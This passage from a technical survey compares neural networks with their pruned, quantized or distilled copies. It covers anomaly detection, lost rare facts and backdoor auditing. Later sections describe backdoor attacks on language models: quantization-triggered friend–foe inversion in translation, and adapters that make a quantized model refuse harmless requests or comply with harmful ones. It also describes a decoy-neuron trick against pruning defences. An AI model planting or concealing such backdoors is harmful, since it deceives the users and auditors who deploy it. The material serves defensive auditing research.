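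A student can also be smaller than its teacher. Stoian and colleagues use a six-layer student with random starting weights and a pretrained twelve-layer teacher. AUROCs for disagreement between the two ranged from 0.630 on liver scans to 0.893 on one set of retinal images. Disagreement was the best of the three signals in their detector on four of the six datasets. Combining all three signals raised the AUROC to 0.842 on the liver scans and 0.968 on the retinal images, so disagreement seems to work best on medical images when combined with other signals.

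### Results on harder datasets

MVTec AD is now too easy a benchmark to distinguish the best methods. The table shows AUROCs for detecting defective images when one model covers every product in a dataset. The figures in the first three rows come from Wang and colleagues, except those for MVTec LOCO, which come from Park and colleagues.

| Method | MVTec AD | VisA | Real-IAD | MVTec LOCO | HSS-IAD |
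|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse distillation (2022) | 0.946 | 0.924 | 0.824 | 0.737 | 0.692 |
| Dinomaly | 0.996 | 0.987 | 0.893 | 0.820 | 0.777 |
| Wang and colleagues | 0.997 | 0.992 | 0.913 | – | 0.804 |
| Park and colleagues | 0.997 | 0.988 | 0.887 | 0.861 | – |

HSS-IAD contains metal parts such as engine castings and sheet steel, on which ordinary machining marks can look like defects. If the scores of good and defective images followed normal distributions with equal variance, a detector with an AUROC of 0.997 would catch about 94% of defects at a 1% false positive rate, while one with an AUROC of 0.804 would catch about 13%. Locating the exact defective pixels is harder still, and the average precision of Wang and colleagues' method at this fell from 71.4% on MVTec AD to 24.2% on HSS-IAD.

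Some of the remaining errors come from logical defects, in which each part looks normal but one is missing or in the wrong place. The empty background where a part is missing looks like any other background, so the teacher and student may well agree on it. Wang and colleagues' average precision was only about 50% on the transistors in MVTec AD, and they attribute this to such defects. Bergmann and colleagues' combined detector also did worst on transistors.

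Covering all products with one model also makes the task harder. On MVTec AD, reverse distillation has an AUROC of 0.984 with a separate model for each product and 0.946 with a shared one. This fits the idea that a student should learn as little as possible beyond what is normal for its task. A factory that has room to store several models may therefore do better with separate ones, although the difference has almost disappeared for the newest methods on this dataset.

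### A student that agrees with its teacher on unfamiliar inputs

Training a small student only on normal data does not guarantee that it will disagree with its teacher on other data. In *Knowledge Distillation of a Normalising Flow for Real-Time Anomaly Detection*, Abson, Canelli and colleagues (2026) wanted a small student that would give the same anomaly scores as its teacher, including on unusual events. Their teacher detects such events well but is far too large for the hardware of the first filter at the Large Hadron Collider, where particles collide 40 million times a second and the filter has about a microsecond to decide whether to keep an event.

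The teacher is a normalizing flow with about 2.6 million parameters. It learns how probable each event is under the Standard Model, the established theory of particle physics, and gives improbable events high scores. The student has 7,937 parameters, about 325 times fewer. It learned to predict the teacher's score on a logarithmic scale from 2.8 million simulated Standard Model events. An event in the most unusual 1% scores about 2 on this scale, and one in the top 0.1% scores about 3.

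Abson and colleagues then tested both networks on four kinds of hypothetical new particle that were absent from training. The student's AUROC was within about 0.001 of the teacher's on all four, with the largest change from 0.908 to 0.907. The two networks' scores for individual events also matched closely, though they differed more on the most unusual events, and the teacher scored some of the new signals noticeably higher than the student did. A detector relying on disagreement between these two networks would probably have missed most of the new particles.

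Three differences from factory inspection may explain the close match. The student predicted a single number instead of a detailed description of every part of an image. Its training data included rare Standard Model events with high scores, so it had examples of what makes an event unusual. The new signals also overlapped with ordinary events, since even the teacher's AUROC ranged only from 0.740 to 0.908. These are guesses, but they suggest that someone who wants disagreement should train the student to match rich features, not just a final score.

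Abson and colleagues also compressed the student further, with the number of bits for each weight learned during training. One signal's AUROC fell by only 0.012, but its detection rate at a false positive rate of one in 10,000 fell from 7.5% to 0.6%.

### Defects in the training data

A factory may not know that all its training images are free of defects. If the student trains on a scratched part, it can learn to reproduce the teacher's features on the scratch and then fail to flag it. In *Isolating to Harness*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this by moving defective images from the MVTec AD test set into the training set until they made up 10% of it. They then tested both with and without the moved images. SoftPatch, in the last row of the table, filters out suspicious patches and compares new images with a stored collection of normal ones instead of using distillation.

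| Method | AUROC, training defects excluded from test | AUROC, training defects included |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse distillation | 0.972 | 0.708 |
| Dinomaly | 0.989 | 0.704 |
| Cross-division distillation, from reverse distillation | 0.984 | 0.971 |
| Cross-division distillation, from Dinomaly | 0.992 | 0.983 |
| SoftPatch | 0.985 | 0.984 |

Contamination did little harm to the detection of new defects, but it made the defects in the training set hard to detect. At 10% contamination, these would make up roughly a third of the defective images in the second test. For the average to fall to about 0.7, they must have scored lower than most good test images, presumably because the student had trained on them and not on the good test images. This is a severe test, because the same photographs appear in training and testing. A new defect similar to these would probably be easier to detect.

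Liu and colleagues' remedy, cross-division distillation, uses students that have not seen a particular defect to correct one that has. In each pass through the data, it works as follows:

1. The method ranks the training images by how closely the main student matches the teacher. The best-matching images, up to half of the total, count as probably normal.
2. It splits the remaining images at random into two or three divisions, and adds the probably normal images to each. A separate student trains on each division.
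3. For each image in a division, a student from another division produces the target features. That student has not trained on this particular scratch, so it tends to produce normal features in its place.
4. The main student learns to produce these targets. It also learns directly from the teacher on the probably normal images.

The factory keeps only the main student, so inspection takes no longer than before. Training on one product took 45 minutes instead of 9 and needed about twice the memory.

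Most of the improvement comes from splitting the data. A basic version, with an even split and targets from the other divisions, raised reverse distillation's score from 0.708 to 0.963 in the second test. The other steps added less than 0.01 there, though they improved the detection of new defects from 0.967 to 0.984.

Liu and colleagues argue that filtering wastes useful data, because most of a defective image is still normal. Their results only partly support this. SoftPatch detected defective images on MVTec AD about as well as the better version of their method. On VisA, a harder dataset, with 5% contamination and the training defects included, SoftPatch scored 0.924 and their method scored 0.976. Their method also located defects better on both datasets.

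The remedy depends on the defects differing from one another. Liu and colleagues found that, at 40% contamination, spreading each type of defect across both divisions lowered performance only slightly, but they warn that near-identical defects could weaken the method further. If a machine left the same mark on every tenth part, the mark would appear in every division, and all the students could learn it as normal. Inspecting the highest-scoring training images would then miss the marked parts, because they would score low. The factory would need to have a person check a random sample, or train on parts from a batch it has already inspected.

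## What pruned and quantized copies lose first

Pruned and quantized copies differ from the original because they have fewer or coarser weights. Nobody chooses which behaviours they lose, whereas a developer makes an anomaly-detecting student differ from its teacher by restricting its training data. On ordinary data, the answers that change are mostly ones the original was unsure about, including many unusual, ambiguous and mislabelled cases. Ordinary backdoors usually survive compression, so a compressed copy is a poor comparison model for finding them.

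### Images on which pruned networks change their answer

To separate the effects of pruning from training noise, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained 30 networks at each level of pruning. Every network started from random weights, and training gradually set the smallest weights to zero. For each image i, they found the most frequent label among the 30 unpruned networks, yᵢ,₀, and among the 30 networks with a fraction t of their weights removed, yᵢ,ₜ. The image is a *pruning-identified exemplar* if the two labels differ:

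PIEᵢ,ₜ = 1 if yᵢ,₀ ≠ yᵢ,ₜ, and 0 otherwise

The test doesn't require true labels. Hooker and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, and also on networks whose weights they had rounded after training. The table shows the ImageNet results for 50,000 test images in 1,000 classes. The last column gives the number of classes whose accuracy changed by significantly more or less than the average.

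| Compression | Accuracy | Exemplars | Classes affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% of weights removed | 76.46% | 1,819 | 68 |
| 50% removed | 75.87% | 2,193 | 170 |
| 70% removed | 75.02% | 3,073 | 372 |
| 90% removed | 72.60% | 5,136 | 637 |
| 16-bit weights | 76.65% | 2,019 | 58 |
| 8-bit weights, dynamic range | 76.10% | 2,193 | 144 |
| 8-bit weights, fixed-point | 76.46% | 2,093 | 119 |

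At 90% pruning, about one image in ten is an exemplar. The smaller counts at milder settings may have little to do with compression. Rounding weights to 16 bits barely changes a network, but it produced more exemplars than removing 30% of the weights. Many of these are probably images on which the 30 networks were almost evenly split, so a few changed votes were enough to change the result. Comparing two separate groups of 30 unpruned networks would show how many exemplars appear without any compression. The counts of affected classes need similar caution, because testing 1,000 classes at the 5% significance level flags about 50 by chance.

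Hooker and colleagues then asked 85 people to describe 1,230 ImageNet images without knowing which were exemplars:

| Description | Exemplars | Other images |
|---|---|---|
| Several objects, so several labels could be right | 59.15% | 39.53% |
| Class very similar to another, such as two kinds of crab | 43.55% | 8.9% |
| Wrong or inadequate label | 20.05% | 8.90% |
| Cartoon, painting or sculpture | 5.76% | 3.43% |
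| Blur, poor contrast, added text or similar | 13.72% | 14.37% |

Most of these images are hard because the task is unclear. The unpruned networks also did badly on them, with 39.81% accuracy compared with 76.75% on the whole test set. The exemplars could help someone cleaning a dataset find wrong labels, but anyone looking for triggers would have to sort through thousands of ambiguous images, such as pictures that show both a canoe and a paddle.

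Pruned networks are less accurate than unpruned ones on corrupted images, although visibly corrupted images were no more common among the exemplars. When Hooker and colleagues artificially corrupted the test images, networks with 90% of their weights removed were, in relative terms, 40.11% less accurate than unpruned networks under one kind of grainy noise and 7.73% less accurate under changes in brightness.

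### Effects on under-represented groups

In a follow-up, *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020), Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues examined whether the errors affect some groups of people more than others. They trained networks to recognize blond hair in CelebA, where blond women make up 14% of the training images and blond men only 0.85%. Removing 95% of the weights lowered overall accuracy only from 94.73% to 93.39%. But the share of non-blond men whom the networks labelled blond rose by 49.54% in relative terms, compared with 6.32% for non-blond women.

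These relative increases start from low false positive rates, which rose from 0.93% to about 1.4% for men and from 4.12% to about 4.4% for women. The pruned networks also missed more blond people, and here the increase was larger for women (from 19% to 27%) than for men (from 63% to 68%). Pruning therefore made an existing bias worse in some respects, but the relative increase in false positives alone exaggerates how unequal the effect was.

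The follow-up also provides a graded version of the exemplar test, because a comparison of most frequent labels can miss large changes. Suppose 16 of 30 unpruned networks label a sign "stop" and 14 label it "speed limit", and pruning reverses the counts. The sign is an exemplar although the counts moved by only two votes. If pruning instead changes the vote on another sign from 30–0 to 16–14, that sign is not an exemplar. The graded score adds up the absolute changes in the votes for each label:

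d = Σᵢ |bᵢ − vᵢ|

where bᵢ and vᵢ are the numbers of unpruned and pruned networks that choose label i. It gives 2 + 2 = 4 for the first sign and 14 + 14 = 28 for the second. A checker can rank all images by this score and inspect as many as time allows. Hooker and colleagues found that attributes that were rare in the training data were over-represented among the high-scoring images.

Both versions require training dozens of new networks. They also compare networks trained on the same data, so if that data contains triggers, the pruned and unpruned networks may all learn the backdoor and agree on triggered inputs.

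### Quantized classifiers under distribution shift

Someone checking a single suspect model can quantize it in minutes. In *Characterizing and Understanding the Behavior of Quantized Models for Reliable Deployment*, Hu, Xie and colleagues (2022) used Google's TensorFlow Lite and Apple's CoreML to make 8-bit and 16-bit copies of eight networks trained on images or film reviews. They compared each network with its copies on ordinary test data and on 42 sets of shifted data, such as digits with fog added, animals photographed by different camera traps and reviews from another website.

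Models disagreed with their copies on more inputs in shifted data than in ordinary data in 82% of comparisons. The largest increase was for a small digit classifier, which disagreed with its 8-bit copy on 14 of 10,000 ordinary images and 542 foggy ones. One 16-bit copy of a wildlife classifier was as accurate as the original on shifted images but labelled 216 of them differently.

The increase in disagreement was not reliable enough to detect distribution shift by itself. In 33 of 38 comparisons, two CIFAR-10 networks disagreed with their 8-bit TensorFlow Lite copies on fewer altered images than ordinary test images. One of these networks disagreed with its copy on 514 ordinary images but only 57 foggy ones.

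Quantizing a copy to fewer bits generally makes it more sensitive to distribution shift. Deng, Luo and colleagues (2025) show in *Test-Time Model Adaptation for Quantized Neural Networks* that the gap between accuracy on ordinary and corrupted ImageNet images widens as the number of bits falls. For linear models, they also derive that the extra loss from quantization on perturbed inputs is proportional to 1/2²ⁿ, where n is the number of bits, so each bit removed quadruples this loss. Real networks are not linear, so the formula is only a rough guide.

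### What disagreement adds to the margin

Most of the disagreements Hu and colleagues found were on inputs the original network was unsure about. For one CIFAR-10 network, 462 of 500 inputs on which all the copies agreed with the original had a top probability of at least 0.8, but only 110 of the 536 inputs with a disagreement did. The best predictor of disagreement was the *margin*, the gap between the two highest probabilities. A simple classifier using only the margin distinguished disagreements from other inputs with an AUROC above 0.90 in 23 of 30 cases, and the lowest AUROC was 0.63.

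If the margin already predicts where a quantized copy will disagree, running the copy adds little information. A simple model explains why. Let m be the difference between the scores of the top two answers, and suppose that rounding adds random noise with standard deviation σ to it. The answer changes if the noise is large enough to reverse the sign of m, which happens with probability

P(change) = Φ(−|m|/σ)

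where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probability is 31% when the margin is half of σ, 16% when it equals σ, 2.3% at 2σ and 0.003% at 4σ. A disagreement at half of σ is close to a coin toss, and reveals almost nothing about the input that the margin did not.

*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) tests this formula on six reward models, which score a language model's responses, each quantized in five ways. In each of the 30 combinations, 88.9% to 100% of the changed preferences had margins below 2σ. The formula slightly overestimated how often preferences changed. The paper's guarantee covers only models that output a single score, so a checker should test the formula on clean data before using it with another kind of model.

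Disagreement between the model and its compressed copy is most informative when the margin is wide, because rounding noise should almost never cause it there. A checker can use clean data to estimate σ, the standard deviation of the change in margin, and investigate only disagreements with margins above, say, 4σ. This should remove most false alarms caused by ambiguous inputs. One possible cause of such a wide-margin disagreement is a backdoor designed to activate after quantization.

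A faulty conversion can also make the copy disagree with the original. Hu and colleagues found 238 disagreements for which the original's two highest probabilities differed by more than 0.95, and all of them came from TensorFlow Lite's 8-bit copies. The checker should therefore quantize the model with a second tool before attributing a disagreement to the input.

Hu and colleagues also tried adding the inputs on which the models disagreed to the training data. For one wildlife classifier, retraining resolved all but 24 of 469 disagreements but created 438 new ones. Some of the old disagreements were bound to disappear because the training targeted them, but the number of new ones suggests that chance largely determines which inputs fall on the wrong side of a close decision.

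### Changed answers in language models

Khan and T found that quantization can change many of a language model's answers while leaving average accuracy almost the same. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) calls a change from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, a *flip*. Across six ways of quantizing models and seven tests, accuracy changed by no more than about 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Flips don't include changes from one wrong answer to another, which would have raised the count on multiple-choice tests by another 20–40%.

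Gains and losses nearly cancel because models are less sure of their wrong answers, so compression changes those more often. This offsets the fact that a changed wrong answer may only become another wrong one. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the average gap between Llama-2-70B's top two options was 0.758 when it was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. One 4-bit copy changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones. If the original had answered 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, the copy would lose 30 of them and change 53 wrong answers. If half of those became right, it would gain about 26, so accuracy would fall by only 0.4 percentage points even though 56 answers had switched between right and wrong.

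Compressed models often change answers even when their accuracy stays the same. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examines 1,707 evaluations of compressed models and finds 145 in which accuracy exactly matched the original's. In half of these, more than 7% of answers had changed between right and wrong. In the most extreme case, 34 of 198 questions (17.17%) went from right to wrong and another 34 went from wrong to right.

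Some changes in a quantized copy's answers have nothing to do with quantization. *Chinese Decision* (2026) compares three small language models with their 8-bit copies on 307,900 decisions and finds that 0.81–1.08% of the answers change. But merging an adapter, a small set of separately trained weights, into the main weights alone changes 0.45–0.68%. A checker should first measure this background disagreement by comparing two versions of the model that are meant to be equivalent.

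The total variation between the original's and the copy's next-token distributions, ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|, gives a good estimate of how many decisions the copy changes. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Almeida Felicio (2026) compared 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies with their 19 originals. The share of positions where the top token changed was typically 1.05 times the average total variation, so an average of 0.04 implies changes at about 4% of positions. KL divergence is less reliable for comparing results across models and texts. When two compression methods differed by at least 10% in how many top tokens they changed, ranking them by KL gave the wrong order in 11% of cases, compared with 1% for total variation.

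### Rare facts and existing failures

Compression can cause a model to lose more correct answers than it gains. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) rounds the numbers passed between a model's layers to 4 bits, which usually does more damage than rounding only the weights. Even with the best settings, each of four models got 139–164 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and got only 44–58 right that it had previously missed. The losses were concentrated among facts that few of the other models knew, which probably appear rarely in training data. Random noise of the same strength removed more facts than rounding did, but in the same pattern, so the pattern isn't specific to rounding.

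A copy can lose only part of what the original model learned about a rare item. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) reports that heavily quantized small models still write rare words that they can no longer define, so checking only whether a word appears would miss the loss. Internal features can also change before average performance does. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) cites work by Duan in which 7-bit quantization of Gemma-2-2B degraded 18.7% of its active features, although the model predicted text better on average.

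Compression also makes some existing failures more frequent. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) finds that quantized AI agents mostly repeat mistakes that the originals already made, and that only 0.18% of failures were novel. Gemma-4, for example, already tended to invent plausible but non-existent tools, and quantization strengthened this tendency. The reason is again the small margin between choices. When a decision is close, a small change tends to promote the second choice, which the original would occasionally have made anyway. A quantized copy might therefore help an auditor find a weak tendency in the suspect model by making it more frequent. The auditor could look for it in the copy's failures, then try to reproduce it by running the original many more times.

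### Removing a backdoor by pruning

Triggers are rare too, so it is tempting to infer that compression will remove a backdoor before it harms ordinary behaviour. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, built a defence around removing the neurons that are idle on clean data. It has three steps:

1. The defender runs clean inputs through the network and records the average output of each neuron in the last convolutional layer.
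2. The defender removes neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, until accuracy on clean data falls below a chosen level.
3. The defender fine-tunes the remaining network on clean data.

In their tests, the first neurons removed contributed nothing on either clean or triggered inputs. Removing the next group disabled the backdoor, and clean accuracy fell only after that. The backdoor failed only once 68–82% of the layer's neurons were gone, so light pruning would have left it intact.

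Fine-tuning alone can fail because it doesn't change neurons that are inactive on every clean input. The table shows attack success for three tasks. On traffic signs, any wrong label counts as a success, which makes the attack easier.

| Task | No defence | Pruning only | Fine-tuning only | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech recognition | 77% | 13% | 43.5% | 2% |
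| Traffic signs | 99.1% | 35% | 92.1% | 28.8% |

Liu and colleagues also designed an attack against pruning. The attacker trains a clean network, removes its inactive neurons, trains the rest on poisoned data, and then puts the removed neurons back as decoys. A defender who prunes this network removes the decoys first. On face recognition, pruning lowered clean accuracy below 23% before it disabled the backdoor. Fine-pruning, which adds fine-tuning after pruning, still reduced attack success to zero on faces and speech and to 36.6% on traffic signs. It worked because clean inputs also activated the neurons that served the backdoor, so fine-tuning could change those neurons.

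Fine-pruning did much worse in later tests. In the 2021 test by Li and colleagues, attacks still succeeded 67% of the time on average after fine-pruning. That average includes 99.73% for a simple patch, 93.62% for a faint picture over the whole image and 29.88% for an attack with correct-looking labels. They suggest that the same neurons served both the backdoor and the ordinary task because their network had so few neurons in its last convolutional layer. But removing neurons should not by itself strengthen a backdoor, and fine-tuning alone did better, so the training settings may also have mattered.

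Other experiments support the idea of shared neurons. *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (2020) repeats the face-recognition attack with different training settings. Clean inputs then activate the backdoor neurons, so fine-pruning fails even though the attack wasn't designed to evade it. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) finds the same problem in spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in brief pulses. The attack leaves all training labels correct, so the network learns the trigger with neurons it already uses for ordinary inputs. Pruning until clean accuracy had fallen by 4 points left attack success unchanged in three of the tests and did not consistently reduce it in the others.

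### Why a rare behaviour can survive compression

How often a behaviour appears in the training data is a poor guide to how strongly a network learns it. A rare bird can be hard to learn because it appears in different positions and lighting and may resemble a more common species. But a patch trigger is so simple and consistent that a network can learn it from a few examples and respond to it with a wide margin.

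By the formula for rounding noise, if the margin is σ for a photograph of the rare bird and 6σ for an image with the trigger, quantization changes the model's answer for the photograph 16% of the time and its answer for the triggered image about once in a billion times. *QuantiBias* (2026) similarly argues that language models' refusals of openly harmful requests survive quantization because training gives them wide margins, while bias in open-ended answers gets worse. Backdoor training should also produce wide margins, since the attacker wants the trigger to work every time.

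Direct measurements on image classifiers agree with this. Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, planted a backdoor with a small white square as its trigger, then quantized the networks:

| Dataset | Measure | 32-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | 90.8% | 90.8% | 52.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Attack success | 99.8% | 99.8% | 91.0% |
| GTSRB road signs | Clean accuracy | 96.0% | 96.0% | 95.6% |
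| GTSRB road signs | Attack success | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.3% |

The 8-bit figures are weaker evidence than they seem because the PyTorch function Pandey and Ye used normally leaves convolutional layers, which make up nearly all of their network, at full precision. However, *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) also reports that an ordinary backdoor kept an attack success rate above 90% at 8 bits, compared with 94.9% at 32.

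The 4-bit results on CIFAR-10 are the most worrying for someone checking a model for backdoors. The change in accuracy means the copy must disagree with the original on at least 38% of ordinary images, while the attack success rates mean it can disagree on at most about 9% of triggered ones. A detector that flags disagreement would therefore rank triggered images as less suspicious than ordinary ones, as happened with some of the fine-pruned copies that Xie and colleagues tested.

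Backdoors in language models seem somewhat less robust, but compression still doesn't reliably remove them. *CROW* (2024) reports that one attack with several triggers still succeeded 57.53% of the time on Llama-2-13B after pruning and 31.21% after quantization. On CodeLlama-13B, the two methods barely reduced a success rate of 72.97%. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) tests several ways of choosing what to prune in text classifiers. After pruning and fine-tuning, 28–38% of triggered texts still changed label, compared with 35–42% after fine-tuning alone.

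A backdoor that partly survives compression still produces some disagreement. If the original gives the planted response to every triggered prompt and the copy to 31% of them, the two differ on 69%. A checker's ability to use this signal depends on how often the two also differ on ordinary prompts, and heavy pruning can make them differ very often. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), pruning reduced Llama-3.1-8B's average score on a coding test from 48.99% to 2.23%, while quantization reduced it only to 46.37%. A copy that has lost nearly all its coding ability will disagree with the original on almost any programming task, with or without a trigger.

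## How to check a model whose backdoor appears only after quantization

Ordinary backdoors usually survive quantization, but an attacker can also design one that is inactive at full precision and activates when the user quantizes the model. Researchers call this a quantization-conditioned backdoor. The flaw is in the copy, as with backdoors that appear only after distillation, but here the user plans to run the copy. A disagreement between the two versions is therefore a reason to investigate the quantized model before deploying it.

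### Why a test at full precision is not enough

Quantization stores many different weights as the same value. With a step of 0.1, every weight between 0.25 and 0.35 becomes 0.3. Take a toy model that adds up three weights and answers "friend" if the sum is above −0.25 and "foe" otherwise:

| Model | Weights | Sum at full precision | Weights after rounding | Sum after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
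| A | 0.34, −0.57, 0.04 | −0.19 (friend) | 0.3, −0.6, 0 | −0.30 (foe) |
| B | 0.26, −0.64, −0.04 | −0.42 (foe) | 0.3, −0.6, 0 | −0.30 (foe) |

The two models give opposite answers at full precision but quantize to the same copy. Someone who tests only model A at full precision sees "friend" and cannot tell that the copy will answer "foe".

Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) prove in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* that this can also happen in real networks. Changing one weight within the range that rounds to the same stored value changes the full-precision model's output but not the quantized copy. A large language model has billions of weights that can each change in this way, so a harmless full-precision model and a harmful one can have the same quantized copy.

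In a model without a backdoor, rounding mostly changes answers where the top options were nearly tied. An attacker can make it change particular answers instead. *ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) studies language models that, once quantized, insert a brand name into their answers, refuse harmless requests or comply with harmful ones. These models need no trigger in the prompt, because quantization is the trigger. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (Yang, Tsai and Yu, 2026) considers image classifiers whose backdoor also requires a trigger in the input.

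### How large the gap can be

Dardini and colleagues tested two translation models, each with just over a billion parameters, on 1,000 synthetic English military messages. They measured how often the Ukrainian translation swapped friend and foe, for example by turning "enemy" into "ally". BLEU is a standard score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a reference translation. NF4 is a 4-bit format whose 16 values are spaced to suit normally distributed weights.

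| Model | Precision | Friend–foe terms inverted | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200 | 16-bit | 0.00% | 22.87 |
| NLLB-200 | 8-bit | 55.96% | 17.32 |
| NLLB-200 | 4-bit (NF4) | 82.27% | 17.17 |
| M2M100 | 16-bit | 0.00% | 33.42 |
| M2M100 | 8-bit | 83.32% | 27.13 |
| M2M100 | 4-bit (NF4) | 85.02% | 31.30 |

The number of bits does not determine whether the backdoor activates. In a separate test of models whose backdoors were designed for 8-bit quantization, NLLB-200 inverted 83.99% of the terms at 8 bits and 46.33% in NF4, but only 5.12% in two other 4-bit formats. M2M100 inverted 86.44% at 8 bits and 5.46% in NF4.

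These figures come from single training runs on template-based text, so they show that the attack is possible but not how well it would work on real messages. The 8-bit rate for NLLB-200 differs by 28 points between the two tests, which suggests the exact percentages are unreliable. The attack also lowered BLEU by about 6 points at 8 bits in the main test. This 8-bit method normally loses very little quality, so a user who compared BLEU before and after quantization might have become suspicious.

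In the same study, a paired comparison of political summaries from two other models showed a rightward shift of 0.22 to 0.33 on a 0–1 scale after quantization. Testing only the full-precision models would have missed this shift.

### Auditing both precisions

An audit of a model before deployment could go as follows:

1. Quantize the model exactly as it will run, and test that file with the software that will run it.
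2. Prepare prompts with known acceptable answers, and group them by correct answer and by topic.
3. Give both precisions the same prompts, with random sampling switched off.
4. In each group, compare the answers and the decision margins.
5. Do the same with a known benign model under the same quantizer, and reject the file if any group shifts much more than it does there.

*Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for most of these steps. They studied adapters that specialize a language model for a task. In their attack, the main model is trustworthy and the adapter looks harmless, but the adapter changes certain decisions once the user quantizes the main model. The table shows how often each adapter gave the attacker's chosen answer on the targeted inputs.

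| Task | Attacked, full precision | Attacked, NF4 | Benign, full precision | Benign, NF4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking unsafe content | 7.33% | 70.67% | 7.33% | 7.67% |
| Classifying financial news | 1.33% | 99.67% | 0.00% | 0.33% |
| Choosing a software function | 0.00% | 96.80% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The auditor should test **the exact file** the user will run, because small changes in how the user prepares the model can greatly change how often the attack succeeds. GPTQ, a common quantization method, uses sample text to decide how to round. On the function task, the attack succeeded 96.80% of the time with one sample and 32.80% with another. With a different method, AWQ, the attack succeeded 92.80% of the time when the adapter stayed separate and 1.60% when Li and colleagues merged the adapter into the model before quantizing. Passing the audit therefore doesn't show that another file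 made from the same weights is safe, and the auditor should repeat the audit whenever the settings change. If the auditor doesn't yet know the final format, testing several quantizers is a partial substitute.

**The answers.** For each group of n prompts, Li and colleagues compute

H = (number of prompts answered correctly at full precision and wrongly after quantization) / n

and reject the adapter if H exceeds a tolerance. Corrections do not cancel new errors. Suppose the full-precision model blocks 56 of 60 unsafe requests. The quantized model lets through 9 of those 56 but blocks 3 that the original missed, so it blocks 50 in total. Accuracy falls by 10 points, but H is 9/60, or 15%.

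With 60 prompts per group, this audit rejected the attacked adapters 99–100% of the time across three tasks and five quantization methods. It wrongly rejected the benign adapters in 4% of audits for one combination of task and method, 1% for another and none for the other 13. The tolerance was 12.5% for unsafe content but a very loose 50% for the other two tasks. On those two tasks, the attack succeeded only 33–50% of the time under some settings it had not been designed for, and such an adapter would probably pass. A stricter tolerance could reject benign adapters, because ordinary rounding can also do a lot of damage. AWQ reduced the benign financial adapter's F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, from 95.58% to 78.74%.

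Grouping requests by topic matters because an attack may target a narrow subject. If it affects only requests about controlled drugs, which make up 5% of the unsafe requests in the test, H for all unsafe requests will rise by at most 5 points. A separate group for drug requests would show the change clearly.

The **decision margin** is the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for the best alternative. It can reveal a shift before any answer changes. Li and colleagues knew the planted answer, so they compared its score directly with the correct answer's. Quantization moved the attacked adapters' margins far enough that the planted answer outscored the correct one, while the benign adapters' margins changed little. An auditor who doesn't know the planted answer can check whether the same wrong answer repeatedly gains on the correct one.

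Rounding noise should shift margins in both directions, whereas a planted behaviour shifts them in one. If the changes have a standard deviation of 1, an average fall of 0.5 over 60 prompts is almost four standard errors from zero. This calculation assumes that the prompts are independent, but the same rounding errors affect every prompt, so similar prompts may shift together even in a model without a backdoor.

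The auditor needs a benign model for comparison, ideally one with the same architecture and a similar task, because its shift shows how much the quantizer does by itself. Comparing internal features may also help. At each layer, Seo and colleagues measured the distance between the full-precision and quantized models' features, divided by the length of the full-precision features. On harmless prompts, models with quantization-conditioned backdoors drifted further than clean versions of the same models did under the same quantizer. An auditor usually wouldn't have a clean version and would have to use a less closely matched model, which would make a small excess in drift harder to interpret.

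### Searching for inputs on which two versions differ

The audit can fail if the auditor's prompts don't cover the affected topic, or if the backdoor also needs a trigger in the input. An automated search can look for disagreements on inputs that nobody thought to test.

*DiffChaser* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2019) is an early tool for finding inputs that an image classifier and its quantized copy label differently. The two networks have almost the same decision boundaries, so these inputs should lie close to those boundaries. DiffChaser makes 1,000 noisy versions of an image and favours those for which the top two classes have nearly equal scores. It then combines and alters these until the two networks give different labels. When the copies stored some or all of their weights in 16 bits instead of 32, it found such an input for 82–100% of starting images.

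Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications*, made the search much faster with a tool called DFLARE. It needs only the two models' output probabilities, and its loop is simple:

1. Start with an image that both models label the same way.
2. Alter the best image so far by adding noise, blurring it or changing some pixels.
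3. If the labels now differ, stop.
4. Otherwise, keep the altered image if its score is at least as high as the previous best.
5. Choose the next alteration, favouring kinds that have raised the score before, and return to step 2.

The score is

score = |p − q| / 0.001 + new

where p and q are the two models' highest probabilities, and "new" is 1 if this pair of outputs differs from those already seen and 0 otherwise. If the original gives "stop" a probability of 0.91 and the copy gives it 0.88, the first term is 30. An altered image with probabilities of 0.85 and 0.79 scores 60, so the search continues from there. The "new" term matters mainly when two images have almost the same gap, and it keeps the search from getting stuck.

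DFLARE found a disagreement from every starting image for all 21 pairs of original and compressed models. It needed about 25 queries on average, compared with 3,643 for DiffChaser. On ordinary test images, three of these pairs disagreed at most 0.62% of the time. *DiffGAN* (2024) also generates images on which two models disagree, but mainly to help developers choose between models of similar accuracy.

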